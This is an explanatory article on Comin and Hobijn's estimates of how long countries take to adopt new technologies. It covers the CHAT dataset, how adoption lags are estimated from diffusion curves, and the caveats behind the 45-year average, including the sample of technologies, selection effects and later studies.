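# Comin and Hobijn's estimates of how long countries take to adopt new technologies, and their use in forecasting AI

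## What the CHAT dataset records and what an adoption lag means

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention among people, firms and countries. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly for one invention and a few places at a time. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tried to study it across most of the world at once. They estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after they were invented, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Forecasters sometimes start from that figure to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence will spread, so it matters which technologies Comin and Hobijn counted and what they meant by "adopted".

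Comin and Hobijn wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Economists usually start with a production function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and α sets how much capital counts (Comin and Hobijn use 0.3). Statisticians can measure Y, K and L. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody measures it directly, so economists calculate it as whatever value makes the two sides equal. Differences in A account for most of the gap between rich and poor countries. Comin and Hobijn's *Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (2003) cites an earlier finding that physical and human capital leave over 60 percent of the income differences in 1985 unexplained.

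A is a residual, so it includes more than technology. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *The CHAT Dataset*, point out that it may also reflect institutions, climate and policy. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, add idle factories, workers whom firms keep on without enough to do, and inefficiency. Finding out how much of the gap is due to technology requires measuring technology directly, by counting things such as ships, telephones and tons of steel in many countries over many years.

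### From 23 countries to 161

The first dataset covered 25 technologies from 1788 to 2001, but only in 23 leading industrial economies. Comin and Hobijn released the public files as *HCCTA Data* to accompany the version of the study that the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published in January 2004. They warned that a sample of countries that had already succeeded could only support conclusions about successful countries.

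*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) then widened the data to about 115 technologies in over 150 countries. The 2009 public release, named CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology), covers about 104 technologies in 161 countries. The number of technologies probably fell mostly because of a change in how seeds were counted. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014), the 115-technology version had series for particular high-yield crop varieties, while the 2009 release has one averaged series for all crops.

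CHAT contains annual data, with gaps in the early years. Some series, such as steamships, go back to the early nineteenth century, and all of them end by 2003. Charles Kenny and George Yang have since updated the dataset.

Some series measure capital goods, such as the tonnage of sailing ships in a country's fleet, some measure output, such as tons of steel from blast oxygen furnaces, and others count users, such as households that subscribe to cable television. Comin and Hobijn defined "technology" as broadly as they could and left it to whoever uses the data to pick a sensible subset. So "104 technologies" means 104 series, ten of which cover only ships (sail, steam, motor and combinations, by number and again by tonnage).

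Health care accounts for 44 of the 104 series. Transportation has 19; agriculture, telecommunications and textiles have 8 each; steel has 7, finance 5 and tourism 2. Electricity, computers and internet users are grouped separately as general-purpose technologies. The health series include hip replacements, Caesarean sections and the share of cataract patients who go home the same day. All but three of the 44 come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, so they are of little use for studying how technologies spread to poor ones.

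Some countries also split or merged during the two hundred years the data cover. When one piece had most of the territory after a split or before a merger, Comin and Hobijn treated it as the same country throughout, so Russia and the Soviet Union are one entity, as are Germany and West Germany. When the pieces were of roughly equal size, as with Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Korea, they listed the whole and the parts as different countries.

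CHAT records the decline of technologies as well as their spread, including sailing ships, Bessemer steel and checks, which all gave way to something better. Comin and Mestieri report that in the 115-technology version, the fitted curves for 15 technologies sloped downward in at least half of the countries. To study diffusion alone, researchers have to cut such series off somewhere. The 2009 note suggests cutting them off in the year the successor is invented, when the distribution across countries stabilizes, or in each country's own peak year. Cutting at the successor's invention is risky, because poor countries often adopt an old technology long after a newer one exists.

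The gap at the start of the records is more serious. Governments start to publish statistics on a technology once it looks important, after its first years have passed. Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published nothing on their networks until about 1900. Fifteen years after the first car, only France and the United States had figures on car ownership. Comin and Hobijn described this selection effect in 2003. Because of it, the moment of adoption is often missing from the records, and they have to infer it from later years. Inventions that failed are also mostly absent, so any average over these data describes successful technologies.

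### How many people have it, and how much they use it

Economists divide diffusion into two margins. The extensive margin is whether a technology is in use at all, or what share of its potential users has it. In a classic 1957 study of this margin, the economist Zvi Griliches measured the fraction of American farmers who had switched to hybrid corn. The intensive margin is how much of the technology each adopter uses.

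Most CHAT series mix the two. The number of personal computers per person, for example, is a product:

computers per person = (users ÷ population) × (computers ÷ users)

A country where a tenth of the people have two computers each and a country where a fifth have one each both come out at 0.2. The data alone cannot tell them apart. (Comin and Hobijn call such counts "intensive measures", which is a little confusing, since they contain the extensive margin too.)

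Comin and Hobijn had a practical reason to accept the mixture. Griliches's kind of measure requires a survey of individual farms or firms and a decision about who counts as a potential adopter, while national totals require neither. Half a century after Griliches's study, such surveys existed for only a few technologies in a few countries, and the group of potential adopters can grow as a technology improves.

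A better reason is that a share of adopters can hide most of what matters for output. A company where one worker has the new machine counts the same as a company where everyone has it. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around 1910 in countries that all had spindles, and found that most of the difference in productivity came from how many spindles and looms each worker tended.

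### Three different lags

The literature has at least three measures of delay, and people quote them as if they were interchangeable.

The 45-year average is an average of adoption lags. An adoption lag, D = T − v, is the time between a technology's invention in year v and its adoption in a given country in year T. Comin and Hobijn infer T from the shape of the country's diffusion curve, which shows how much of the technology the country uses over time. In their 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, for instance, steam and motor ships have an invention date of 1788 and an estimated adoption date of 1813 in the United States and 1868 in Argentina, so the lags are 25 and 80 years. Each adoption date is the starting date that best fits the later growth of the country's fleet, not the year its first steamship arrived.

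In the model behind the estimate, a technology is a series of improving versions, or vintages, each embodied in its own kind of capital good, and D is also the age of the best vintage in use. A country with an adoption lag of 30 years starts 30 years late and then stays 30 years behind the frontier. Comin and Hobijn assume this constant lag because the data are too sparse to estimate how it changes over time.

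The usage lag compares a country with the United States instead of with the date of invention. Comin and colleagues define it as the number of years before year t that the United States last had the level of use that the country has in year t. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. A usage lag can be calculated without a model, from one figure for the country and a long American series. But it changes from year to year. The average usage lag for electricity went from 46 years in 1950 to 58 in 1990 (over a somewhat larger set of countries), whereas each country has a single adoption lag for electricity.

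Usage lags can mislead in two ways. A lag cannot be longer than the technology has existed, so lags for recent technologies look short. The average lag for the internet in 2002 was 9 years, but the authors date the internet to only 19 years before that. Lags also don't work as a measure where the United States does not lead, and in 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more cell phones per person than the United States.

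The third measure is the time a technology takes to reach a given share of its potential users. In 1996, W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm measured this for American consumers, using a threshold of 25 percent and mostly household durables, and found that the time fell over the twentieth century. This measure covers only the extensive margin. A country can have a short adoption lag and still wait decades before a quarter of its people own the technology. The 45-year average is therefore not an estimate of how long it takes for most people to get a technology, nor of when the first example reaches a country.

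The two measures can differ widely. For cars, the average adoption lag in the 2008 draft is 46 years, while the average usage lag in 1990 was 66 years. Many countries had cars fairly early but then had very few of them, and this holds even though the two averages cover different samples of countries.

### Fifteen technologies, not a hundred

People often write that the 45-year average covers more than 100 technologies. It covers 15. The mistake is easy to make, because the abstract of the CHAT note advertises "over 100 technologies in more than 150 countries", and the article with the average came out a year later, from the same two authors and the same body of data. The article's own abstract gives 15 technologies and 166 countries. (That is five more countries than CHAT has, perhaps because the authors worked from the 2006 version of the data.)

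Earlier versions of Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* add to the confusion because they have the same title but different figures. The 2006 version covered 19 technologies in 21 countries. The 2008 draft covered 15 technologies and 166 countries, as the final article does, but its average adoption lag was 47 years.

The article's sample also differs from CHAT in its mix of technologies. Health care accounts for over two fifths of CHAT but only one of the article's 15 technologies, the MRI scanner. Seven of the 15 are means of transportation. The list below is in order of invention date and comes from the 2008 draft, with one exception. The draft repeats the telegraph's definition under "telephone", evidently by mistake, so the telephone entry here follows the CHAT note.

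| Technology | What the series counts | Invention year | Event behind the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | Tonnage in use | 1788 | First US patent for a steamboat design |
| Railways, passengers | Passenger-kilometers | 1825 | First regular rail service for goods and passengers |
| Railways, freight | Tons of freight | 1825 | Same |
| Telegraph | Telegrams | 1835 | Samuel Morse's telegraph |
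| Telephone | Main lines | 1876 | Alexander Graham Bell's telephone |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours produced | 1882 | First commercial power station, in New York |
| Cars | Passenger cars in use | 1885 | Gottlieb Daimler's first vehicle with an internal combustion engine |
| Trucks | Commercial vehicles in use, typically with buses and taxis | 1885 | Same |
| Aviation, passengers | Passenger-kilometers | 1903 | The Wright brothers' first flight |
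| Aviation, freight | Ton-kilometers | 1903 | Same |
| Blast oxygen steel | Tons of steel | 1950 | Invention of the furnace |
| Personal computers | Computers for one person's use | 1973 | First computer with a microprocessor |
| Cell phones | Users | 1973 | First call from a portable cell phone |
| MRI scanners | Units in place | 1977 | First MRI scanner |
| Internet | People with access | 1983 | Introduction of TCP/IP, the internet's common protocol |

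Railways, road vehicles and aircraft each appear twice, so the 15 technologies represent 12 inventions. Fifteen technologies in 166 countries would make 2,490 pairs, but Comin and Hobijn had more than ten annual observations for 1,278 of them. Those 1,278 pairs include telephones in 142 countries and MRI scanners in 12.

The last column lists different kinds of events. The lag is counted from a patent for steamships, a test flight for aircraft, and a working commercial service for railways and electricity. A decade either way hardly matters for old technologies such as steam and motor ships, whose average lag is 118 years, but it matters a great deal for recent ones. In the draft, the average lag for the internet is 8 years, counted from 1983. Counting from 1993, when web browsers arrived, would put the average country's adoption two years before the invention. For personal computers, the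 average lag is 14 years from the first microprocessor machine of 1973, but it would be 6 years from the first IBM PC of 1981.

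## How the adoption lag is estimated from a diffusion curve

Most records start after the adoption year, T, so Comin and Hobijn infer T from how fast the use of a technology grows in the recorded years. Use tends to grow fast soon after adoption and more slowly later, which means that a country where use is still growing fast probably adopted recently. To estimate T itself, they need a theory of how quickly growth slows.

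Comin and Hobijn set out the theory and the results at length in their October 2008 draft. The average lag is slightly shorter in the published article, so the counts and measures of fit probably differ a little from the draft's too.

### Why growth in use slows down

In the model, new vintages of a technology appear continually, but a country does not get them automatically. A firm has to pay a fixed cost to introduce a vintage, and in return it becomes the only supplier of the machines that embody it. It pays if the profits it expects are worth at least the cost. The cost is higher for vintages close to the world frontier, so it falls as a vintage ages, and firms wait until it has fallen far enough. When the economy grows steadily, the wait is

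D = (μ − 1) ÷ (ϑγ) × ln(1 + b)

Here γ is the rate at which productivity improves from one vintage to the next, ϑ sets how steeply the cost rises near the frontier, and μ is higher when one vintage is a poorer substitute for another. The symbol b stands for barriers to adoption, meaning anything that makes it costlier to introduce a technology in that country. With no barriers there is no lag. Barriers that quadruple the cost cause a lag twice as long as barriers that double it. Comin and Hobijn never measure b. They estimate D from the data, and the formula only explains why countries might differ.

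The formula leaves out the size of the market because Comin and Hobijn assume that a bigger market raises the cost of adoption in the same proportion as the firm's profits. In the model, a rich country therefore uses more of each vintage once it has adopted it, but its wealth does not make it adopt sooner. This assumption separates the date of adoption from the amount of use, and Comin and Hobijn concede that it may fail for particular technologies in particular countries.

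After adoption, a technology becomes more productive for two reasons. The best vintage in use keeps improving at a steady rate γ (the embodiment effect), and the range of vintages widens (the variety effect). Comin and Hobijn assume that a wider range makes production more efficient even if no single machine gets better. The variety effect is strong at first and then fades, because a second year of vintages doubles the range while a forty-first adds only 2.5 percent. As productivity rises, the technology's output gets cheaper and people use more of it, so growth in use is fast at first and later settles to a steady trend.

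Comin and Hobijn's diffusion curve lacks the slow start of the familiar S-curve of technology adoption. S-curves describe the share of potential users who have adopted, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Comin and Hobijn's totals also include how much each adopter uses the technology, and S-curves fit such totals poorly. Their model does predict roughly an S-curve for the share of adopters.

### The equation

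For each technology and country, Comin and Hobijn fit this equation:

m = b₁ + y + b₂t + b₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

- m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, such as tons of shipping, in year t.
- y is the logarithm of real GDP, and y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person.
- T is the adoption year, and T minus the invention year is the lag D.
- b₁ is a constant for each country and technology. It absorbs the units of measurement, the price of equipment and the country's general productivity.
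- b₂ is a steady yearly trend, caused by better vintages and cheaper equipment. It is the same in every country.
- b₃ depends on how readily buyers switch between this technology's products and others. It is also the same in every country.
- μ is 1.3, a value based on estimates of price markups in manufacturing, and α is 0.3, as in the production function.
- ε is the error, the part of m that the equation misses.

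The y on its own means that an economy 10 percent larger uses 10 percent more of the technology, other things equal. The term (1 − α)(y − l) stands in for wages, which raise the price of the technology's output and so reduce demand for it.

T appears only inside ln(t − T), which is the variety effect. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that b₃(μ − 1) equals 1. This term then adds 1/(t − T) to growth each year, which is about 10 percent ten years after adoption and 2.5 percent after forty. If use in one country grew by 10 percent in 1950, after subtracting the trend and the effect of income, that country adopted in 1940. If it grew by 2.5 percent, the country adopted in 1910. A third country with twice as many machines as the first in every year would have the same growth rates, so its adoption date would also be 1940, and b₁ would account for the doubling.

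The same arithmetic shows that the method dates adoption well from early data but very poorly from late data, which is all that many countries have. Suppose the estimate of b₂ is one percentage point too low, so that a point of ordinary trend growth is counted as variety growth. Ten years after adoption, estimated variety growth is 11 percent instead of 10, which dates adoption to nine years back, close to the true figure. Forty years after adoption, the estimate is 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, which dates adoption to 29 years back. If b₂ is instead estimated one point too high, the same forty-year-old adoption is dated to 67 years back.

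### The United States first, then everyone else

Comin and Hobijn fit the equation for each technology in two steps. They first estimate b₁, b₂, b₃ and T from American data alone. Then, for each other country, they hold b₂ and b₃ at the American values and estimate b₁ and T by least squares.

They did this partly because T enters the equation in a way that made it infeasible to fit all the countries together. They also preferred this approach because bad data from one country would affect the results for all the others in a joint estimate, and they judged the American data to be the most reliable. The model also assumes that markets work smoothly, which they thought was closer to the truth in the United States than in countries with heavily distorted markets.

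Merchant ships are an example of the second step. American steam and motor tonnage was already growing slowly early in the records, so the estimated adoption date is early, 1813. Argentina's curve is steeper than America's in most years, and its estimated date is 1868. Japan's is steeper still, which gives 1901, and Nigeria's date is 1959. The level of use does not affect the estimated date, so Japan can have a later date than Argentina even though it had more tonnage.

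The curves fit well for three of the four countries. R², the share of the variation in m that the equation explains, is 0.95 for the United States, 0.96 for Argentina and 0.85 for Nigeria. It is 0.14 for Japan, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet and the equation doesn't allow for such an event. Rebuilding a fleet also produces fast growth, which the method can only treat as error or as a sign of recent adoption.

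### Which estimates survive

Comin and Hobijn discard an estimate as implausible if it puts adoption more than ten years before the invention. They discard it as imprecise if the standard error of T is larger than the square root of the number of years from the invention to 2003. That allows about 15 years for steamships and 4.5 for the internet. Of the 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, 836 pass both tests, 397 are implausible and 45 are imprecise. (These are the figures in the draft's table. Its text has 394 and 51, which do not add up to the total.)

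| Technology | Pairs with enough data | Pairs kept | Kept pairs with negative R² | Mean R² of the other kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 64 | 54 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Railways, passengers | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Railways, freight | 85 | 41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Telegraph | 67 | 44 | 12 | 0.58 |
| Telephone | 142 | 67 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Electricity | 137 | 93 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Cars | 123 | 76 | 11 | 0.67 |
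| Trucks | 109 | 58 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Aviation, passengers | 97 | 50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Aviation, freight | 94 | 29 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Blast oxygen steel | 52 | 39 | 7 | 0.64 |
| Personal computers | 71 | 70 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Cell phones | 85 | 83 | 0 | 0.90 |
| MRI scanners | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Internet | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.94 |
| All | 1,278 | 836 | 59 | 0.81 |

The draft gives three reasons for the implausible estimates. Some series are too noisy to show the bend, so the procedure fits the flat part of the curve and puts adoption far in the past. Some curves bend the wrong way, with growth speeding up, as happened in African countries that went through decolonization or civil war. Other series start long after adoption, when ln(t − T) barely changes from year to year. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), a later study of 25 technologies, traces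 most of its implausible estimates to this last problem. It keeps about the same share of pairs, 65 percent.

Some of the noise may come from the records. Kenny and Yang (2022) extended CHAT to later years in *Technology and Development* and found that some of CHAT's figures differed from those in the sources, possibly because of revisions or slightly different definitions. A small mismatch hardly affects a comparison of levels, but a jump in the middle of a series can change the curve's bend.

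Discarding a third of the estimates can bias the average lag in two opposite directions. An estimate that is fifty years too early often falls before the invention, so the filter for implausible dates removes it, but an estimate that is fifty years too late stays in if its standard error is small. This pushes the average up. The filters also pull the average down because they keep 225 of the 228 country-technology pairs for computers, cell phones, MRI scanners and the internet, which have short lags, but only 611 of the 1,050 pairs for everything else. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

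Comin and Hobijn report that their results barely change when they restore the imprecise estimates, but those are only 45 of the 442 discarded pairs. They also concede that the estimates they kept underrepresent old technologies in poor countries, which may make poor countries' lags look too short.

The average R² of 0.81 overstates how well the curves fit. It leaves out the 59 kept pairs with a negative R², where the fitted curve does worse than a flat line through the average. (This can happen because b₂ and b₃ come from another country.) Use of most technologies also rises over time, so almost any rising curve would account for much of the variation, even if it missed the bend that the dating depends on. Comin and Mestieri removed the trends before measuring the fit and got an average R² of 0.65 for their own, larger set of technologies.

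### The assumptions behind the dates

The estimates depend most on the assumption that b₂ and b₃ are the same everywhere. This assumption fails most visibly for passenger railways and telegraphs, the two technologies with the most negative R²s. Americans' use of both declined in the later part of the records, which distorts the American trend, and Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that this trend does not suit countries where use has not declined. If b₂ is too low, the method attributes the extra growth elsewhere to recent adoption, so some of the estimated adoption dates are probably too late.

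Comin and Hobijn reply in the draft that such cases are a small minority. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, add that formal tests in the published article broadly support a common curve. In their 2017 version, they take b₂ and b₃ from the United States, Britain and France together (with Germany in place of Britain for railways), then check this by letting each country have its own b₃. In 94 percent of cases, they could not reject the hypothesis that a country's b₃ equals the common one. They used a 5 percent significance level, so this is about the rate expected if the hypothesis were true, though noisy data would also make it hard to reject.

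The adoption lags from that check have a correlation of more than 0.9 with the original ones. Comin and Mestieri also tried cutting off each series once use in the leading country began to decline, which deals with the telegraph problem more directly, and got a correlation of 0.94. These results support using the estimates to identify which countries and technologies were slow, but they are less helpful for judging the average lag, because adding twenty years to every lag would leave the correlation unchanged.

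A country's lag may also change over time, although the method assumes it is constant. If it does, Comin and Hobijn expect the estimate to be close to the lag at the time of adoption, because the curve bends most then. This is reassuring only where the records go back to that time.

Comin and Hobijn also assume that GDP per person is unrelated to the error ε. Economic growth can lead a country to use more ships, for example, but an unexplained surge in shipping does not noticeably raise GDP. They argue that the 15 technologies are a small part of what drives an economy, and that GDP follows a nearly straight line (in logarithms) while the use of individual technologies follows a strongly curved one. The assumption is easier to accept for MRI scanners than for railways or electricity. The equation also assumes that use responds one for one to GDP. When Comin and Mestieri estimated that response,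 they got values from about 1.6 to 2, so this assumption looks wrong. However, the lags they obtained had a correlation of 0.95 with those estimated under the one-for-one assumption.

A harder problem is that many other things can slow or speed up growth in use, as happened with the American tractor. Stokey (2021) recounts in *Technology Diffusion* that manufacturers introduced tractors in 1910, but farmers bought few before 1920 and then took until about 1960 to replace their horses and mules. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri explained this by costs. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell most sharply before 1920, while farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply, which made a labor-saving machine worth buying. Comin and Hobijn's equation roughly accounts for wages through GDP per person, but it assumes that equipment gets cheaper at a constant rate, so an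 uneven fall in prices can look like an earlier or later adoption date. Comin and Mestieri say they cannot rule out such omitted influences.

Comin and Hobijn tested the procedure on artificial data. They took their estimated lags for personal computers, used the model to generate forty years of data for each country starting from the invention date, and then applied the two estimation steps to those data. The estimates missed the true lags by an average of 0.04 years, or about two weeks. So the procedure recovers the right lags if the model is true and the data start early. The test cannot show whether the model is true, because the model produced the data.

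### A comparison with history

A better test is to compare the estimates with historical adoption dates, which is possible because the draft's tables list each country's lag relative to the average for the technology. The telephone estimate fits well, since the average lag is 54 years and the American lag is 52 years shorter, which puts American adoption around 1878, two years after Bell's invention. The electricity estimate fits less well. It puts American adoption around 1902, but the invention date of 1882 is the year a commercial power station opened in New York.

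The estimated adoption dates are least plausible for passenger railways. The invention date is 1825, when the first regular rail service began in England, and the average lag is 101 years. The American lag is 44 years shorter than the average, which puts American adoption around 1882, thirteen years after a railroad first crossed the continent. Britain's lag is 5 years longer than the average, which puts British adoption around 1931.

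The British date probably reflects when the records begin more than when Britain adopted railways. T has to be earlier than the first year of data, because a negative number has no logarithm, but no other constraint keeps it from being too late. Comin and Mestieri replaced Britain with Germany for railways because the British data lack the early years.

Even economists who know this literature can take the estimated dates too literally. In the lecture slides *Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) calls them dates of "first arrival", which would be off by a century for British trains. Griliches avoided the problem in his study of hybrid corn by dating the start in each district to the year hybrid seed reached 10 percent of the corn acreage, a date anyone can look up. As Stokey notes in the later article, though, hardly anyone collects such direct evidence across countries, so most of the 166 countries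 have no observed date to compare with the estimate.

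## How to read the 45-year average: differences by technology, country and period

The adoption lags behind the 45-year average range from a few years to almost two centuries. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the mean lag is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. A tenth of the lags are 9 years or shorter, and a tenth are 101 years or longer.

The table below also comes from the draft. Each American lag is the technology's average lag minus the number of years by which the United States led that average, so rounding can make it wrong by a year.

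| Technology | Mean lag | Median lag | 10th to 90th percentile | US lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 118 | 115 | 56–179 | 25 |
| Railways, passengers | 101 | 104 | 65–126 | 57 |
| Railways, freight | 83 | 91 | 32–124 | 48 |
| Electricity | 57 | 67 | 25–74 | 20 |
| Telegraph | 56 | 48 | 17–103 | 35 |
| Telephone | 54 | 59 | 8–100 | 2 |
| Cars | 46 | 44 | 19–67 | 15 |
| Aviation, freight | 44 | 43 | 24–62 | 29 |
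| Trucks | 40 | 35 | 16–65 | 20 |
| Aviation, passengers | 34 | 29 | 21–53 | 26 |
| Blast oxygen steel | 16 | 16 | 9–28 | 8 |
| Cell phones | 15 | 16 | 10–19 | 10 |
| Personal computers | 14 | 14 | 10–17 | 8 |
| Internet | 8 | 8 | 5–11 | 5 |
| MRI scanners | 5 | 5 | 3–7 | 3 |

The ten technologies from before 1950 have an average lag of about 63 years, and the five later ones about 12. Only cars, trucks and air freight come close to the 45-year average. The older technologies also weigh more heavily in that average because they account for 572 of the 836 country-technology pairs. If each group supplied half of the pairs, the average would be about 38 years.

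### Technologies differ more than countries do

Knowing the technology helps more in predicting an adoption lag than knowing the country. Comin and Hobijn fitted each lag as the sum of a country effect, a technology effect and a residual. Technology effects account for 54 percent of the variance, country effects for 18 percent and the residual for 17 percent. The other 11 percent is shared between technology and country effects, because the countries with data on old technologies differ from those with data on new ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the exercise for 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and got 44 percent for technologies and 14 percent for countries.

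Lags still differ by country. The American lags average about 21 years, less than half the overall mean of 45. They average about 28 years for the older technologies and 7 for the newer ones. The two American railway lags are too long to be credible, and without them the overall American average is about 16 years.

Gaps between countries were much wider for older technologies. Sub-Saharan African countries adopted steam and motor ships 24 years later than the average country and the telegraph about 30 years later, but they were at most 2 years late with computers, cell phones and the internet. These figures rest on very few countries (two for the telegraph and three for the internet). Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan adopted telephones 25 years later than average and cars 18 years later, but they adopted the newest technologies about as fast as rich countries. Latin American countries,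 by contrast, adopted most of the older technologies earlier than average and most of the newer ones slightly later.

Japan's lag for steam and motor ships was close to the world average and about 50 years longer than the lag in other OECD countries. By the time of blast oxygen steel, Japan was 5 years ahead of the other OECD countries. Comin and Hobijn point out that Japan and the four East Asian economies grew very fast as they caught up in technology, though the timing alone cannot show which caused which.

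### Newer technologies spread faster

Comin and Hobijn found that the average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. The decline was almost as steep before 1950 as after, so they argue that the trend began long before computers and postwar globalization.

They acknowledge that the trend cannot go on forever. A straight line through the averages in the table falls by about 5 years per decade and reaches zero for technologies invented in the late 1980s. Comin and Mestieri instead fitted a constant percentage decline, under which the lag never reaches zero. Across their 25 technologies, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 65 years.

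Part of the acceleration comes from when the records begin and end. Estimated adoption has to come before a country's first year of data, and a country needs more than ten years of data by 2003 to be included. So a country that started using the internet well after 1993 can't be in the sample, and no internet lag can be much longer than ten years. The estimates bunch at this limit, with the 90th and 99th percentiles both at 11 years. For personal computers and cell phones the limit is about 20 years, and the 99th percentiles are 19 and 20.

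The year the records begin can also determine the estimated lag for older technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate a median lag of 69 years for tractors and 51 years for fertilizer, and in both cases the 99th percentile is the same as the median. With invention dates of 1892 for tractors and 1910 for fertilizer, both lags end in 1961, the first year of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's international farm statistics. So for about half of the countries, the estimated adoption date is just the year the statistics begin.

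The acceleration is probably still real. The limit is 90 years or more for the older technologies, yet their average lags fall from 118 years for ships to about 40 for aircraft. The limits hardly affect the United States, where lags also became much shorter. But the averages for the newest technologies cover only countries that adopted early enough to be in the sample, so the true world averages are probably longer.

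### What a year of delay costs

In the published article, Comin and Hobijn conclude that differences in adoption account for at least 25 percent of the differences in income per person. The draft contains the calculation. If countries differ only in their adoption lags, then in the long run

ln(country's income per person ÷ US income per person) = (0.014 ÷ 0.7) × (US lag − country's lag)

The 0.014 is the growth rate of TFP in American business since the Second World War, 1.4 percent a year. A country one year further behind has 1.4 percent lower TFP. It also accumulates less capital because its capital is less productive, and dividing by 0.7 (labor's share of income) accounts for this. Each year of lag lowers income per person by about 2 percent, so a country 30 years behind the United States would have about 55 percent of American income per person.

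Comin and Hobijn applied the formula to 123 countries, using the country effects from their analysis of variance as the lags. The correlation between the predicted and actual income gaps is 0.51, but the predicted gaps are only about a quarter as large as the actual ones. For a country with a tenth of American income, the lags alone would predict a little over half of American income.

Among rich countries, the predicted gaps are about as large as the actual ones. For poor countries they are smaller, which may be because there are few usable estimates for old technologies there. The country effects allow for the longer average lags of old technologies, but not for the wider gaps between countries in adopting them. Suppose a poor country was 30 years later than average with the telegraph and 2 years later with cell phones. If only the cell phone estimate is usable, the country counts as 2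 years late. This is why Comin and Hobijn say "at least" a quarter.

The calculation shows how large an income gap the lags could produce, but it doesn't establish that they did. It treats the 15 technologies as representative of everything a country uses in production, and it relies on the model's assumption that wealth does not make a country adopt sooner. If poor countries adopt late because they are poor, some of that quarter is an effect of the income gap rather than a cause.

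### Earlier arrival, but less use

Comin and Mestieri estimated the intensity of use as well as the lag. Intensity here is how much of a technology a country uses relative to Western countries, after allowing for its income and its adoption lag. ("Western" here means 17 rich countries, including Japan.)

They found that the gap between Western and other countries narrowed for adoption lags but widened for intensity of use. According to their trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 had a typical lag of 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, the typical intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to about 24 percent.

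Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model. In the simulation, the ratio of Western to non-Western income grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality, so they attribute about 75 percent of the divergence to technology. (Their estimate in the 2013 version was 80 percent.) This is compatible with Comin and Hobijn's estimate of a quarter, which covers only lags, not intensity, and concerns the size of the income gap rather than its growth. In the model, lags cause about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and falling relative intensity causes the divergence in the twentieth. If relative intensity had stayed at its preindustrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

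*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin and colleagues, found that countries' levels of use converged by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result, because the *Five Facts* paper followed each technology as it aged, while Comin and Mestieri compared older inventions with newer ones. Poor countries can narrow the gap in their use of both cars and computers and still end up further behind in computers than they did in cars.

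Kenny and Yang also followed technologies over time, measuring most of them per person, and found that how much poor countries catch up depends on what a technology is for. They separated consumption technologies, which benefit people directly, from production technologies, which firms and farms use to make things. The table shows use in the poorest fifth of countries as a percentage of use in the richest fifth.

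| Technology | Type | Period | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phone subscriptions | Consumption | 1980–2020 | 0% | 64% |
| Passenger cars | Consumption | 1930–2020 | 3% | 33% |
| People with internet access | Consumption | 1990–2020 | 0% | 26% |
| Television sets | Consumption | 1960–2000 | 1% | 19% |
| Fertilizer, per hectare | Production | 1960–2020 | 2% | 7% |
| Steel production | Production | 1980–2020 | 1% | 7% |
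| Electric power consumption | Production | 1970–2010 | 3% | 3% |
| Tractors, per hectare | Production | 1960–2010 | 5% | 3% |

Poor countries caught up much more in their use of consumption technologies than of production technologies. Kenny and Yang acknowledge that these categories are rough. People also use phones and the internet for work, and electricity counts as a production technology only because industry, farms and businesses use most of it. Kenny and Yang also note that a poor country can catch up in income without using every production technology, as long as it approaches the frontier in the goods and services it produces.

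### Mobile networks, solar power and electric cars

Fink and colleagues added six newer technologies to Comin and Mestieri's 25. They found an average lag of 41 years, compared with 42 in Comin and Mestieri's study and 45 in the original. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because all three rely mostly on CHAT and use similar methods. Estimates for individual technologies vary more between studies. The average lag for passenger railways is 101 years in the 2008 draft, 73 in Comin and Mestieri's study and 78 in the WIPO paper.

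The six additions have very different lags. (2G, 3G and 4G are successive generations of mobile phone network.)

| Technology | Event that starts the lag | What the series counts | Mean lag | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | Electricity generated | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | Electric vehicles in use | 37 | 21 of 26 |
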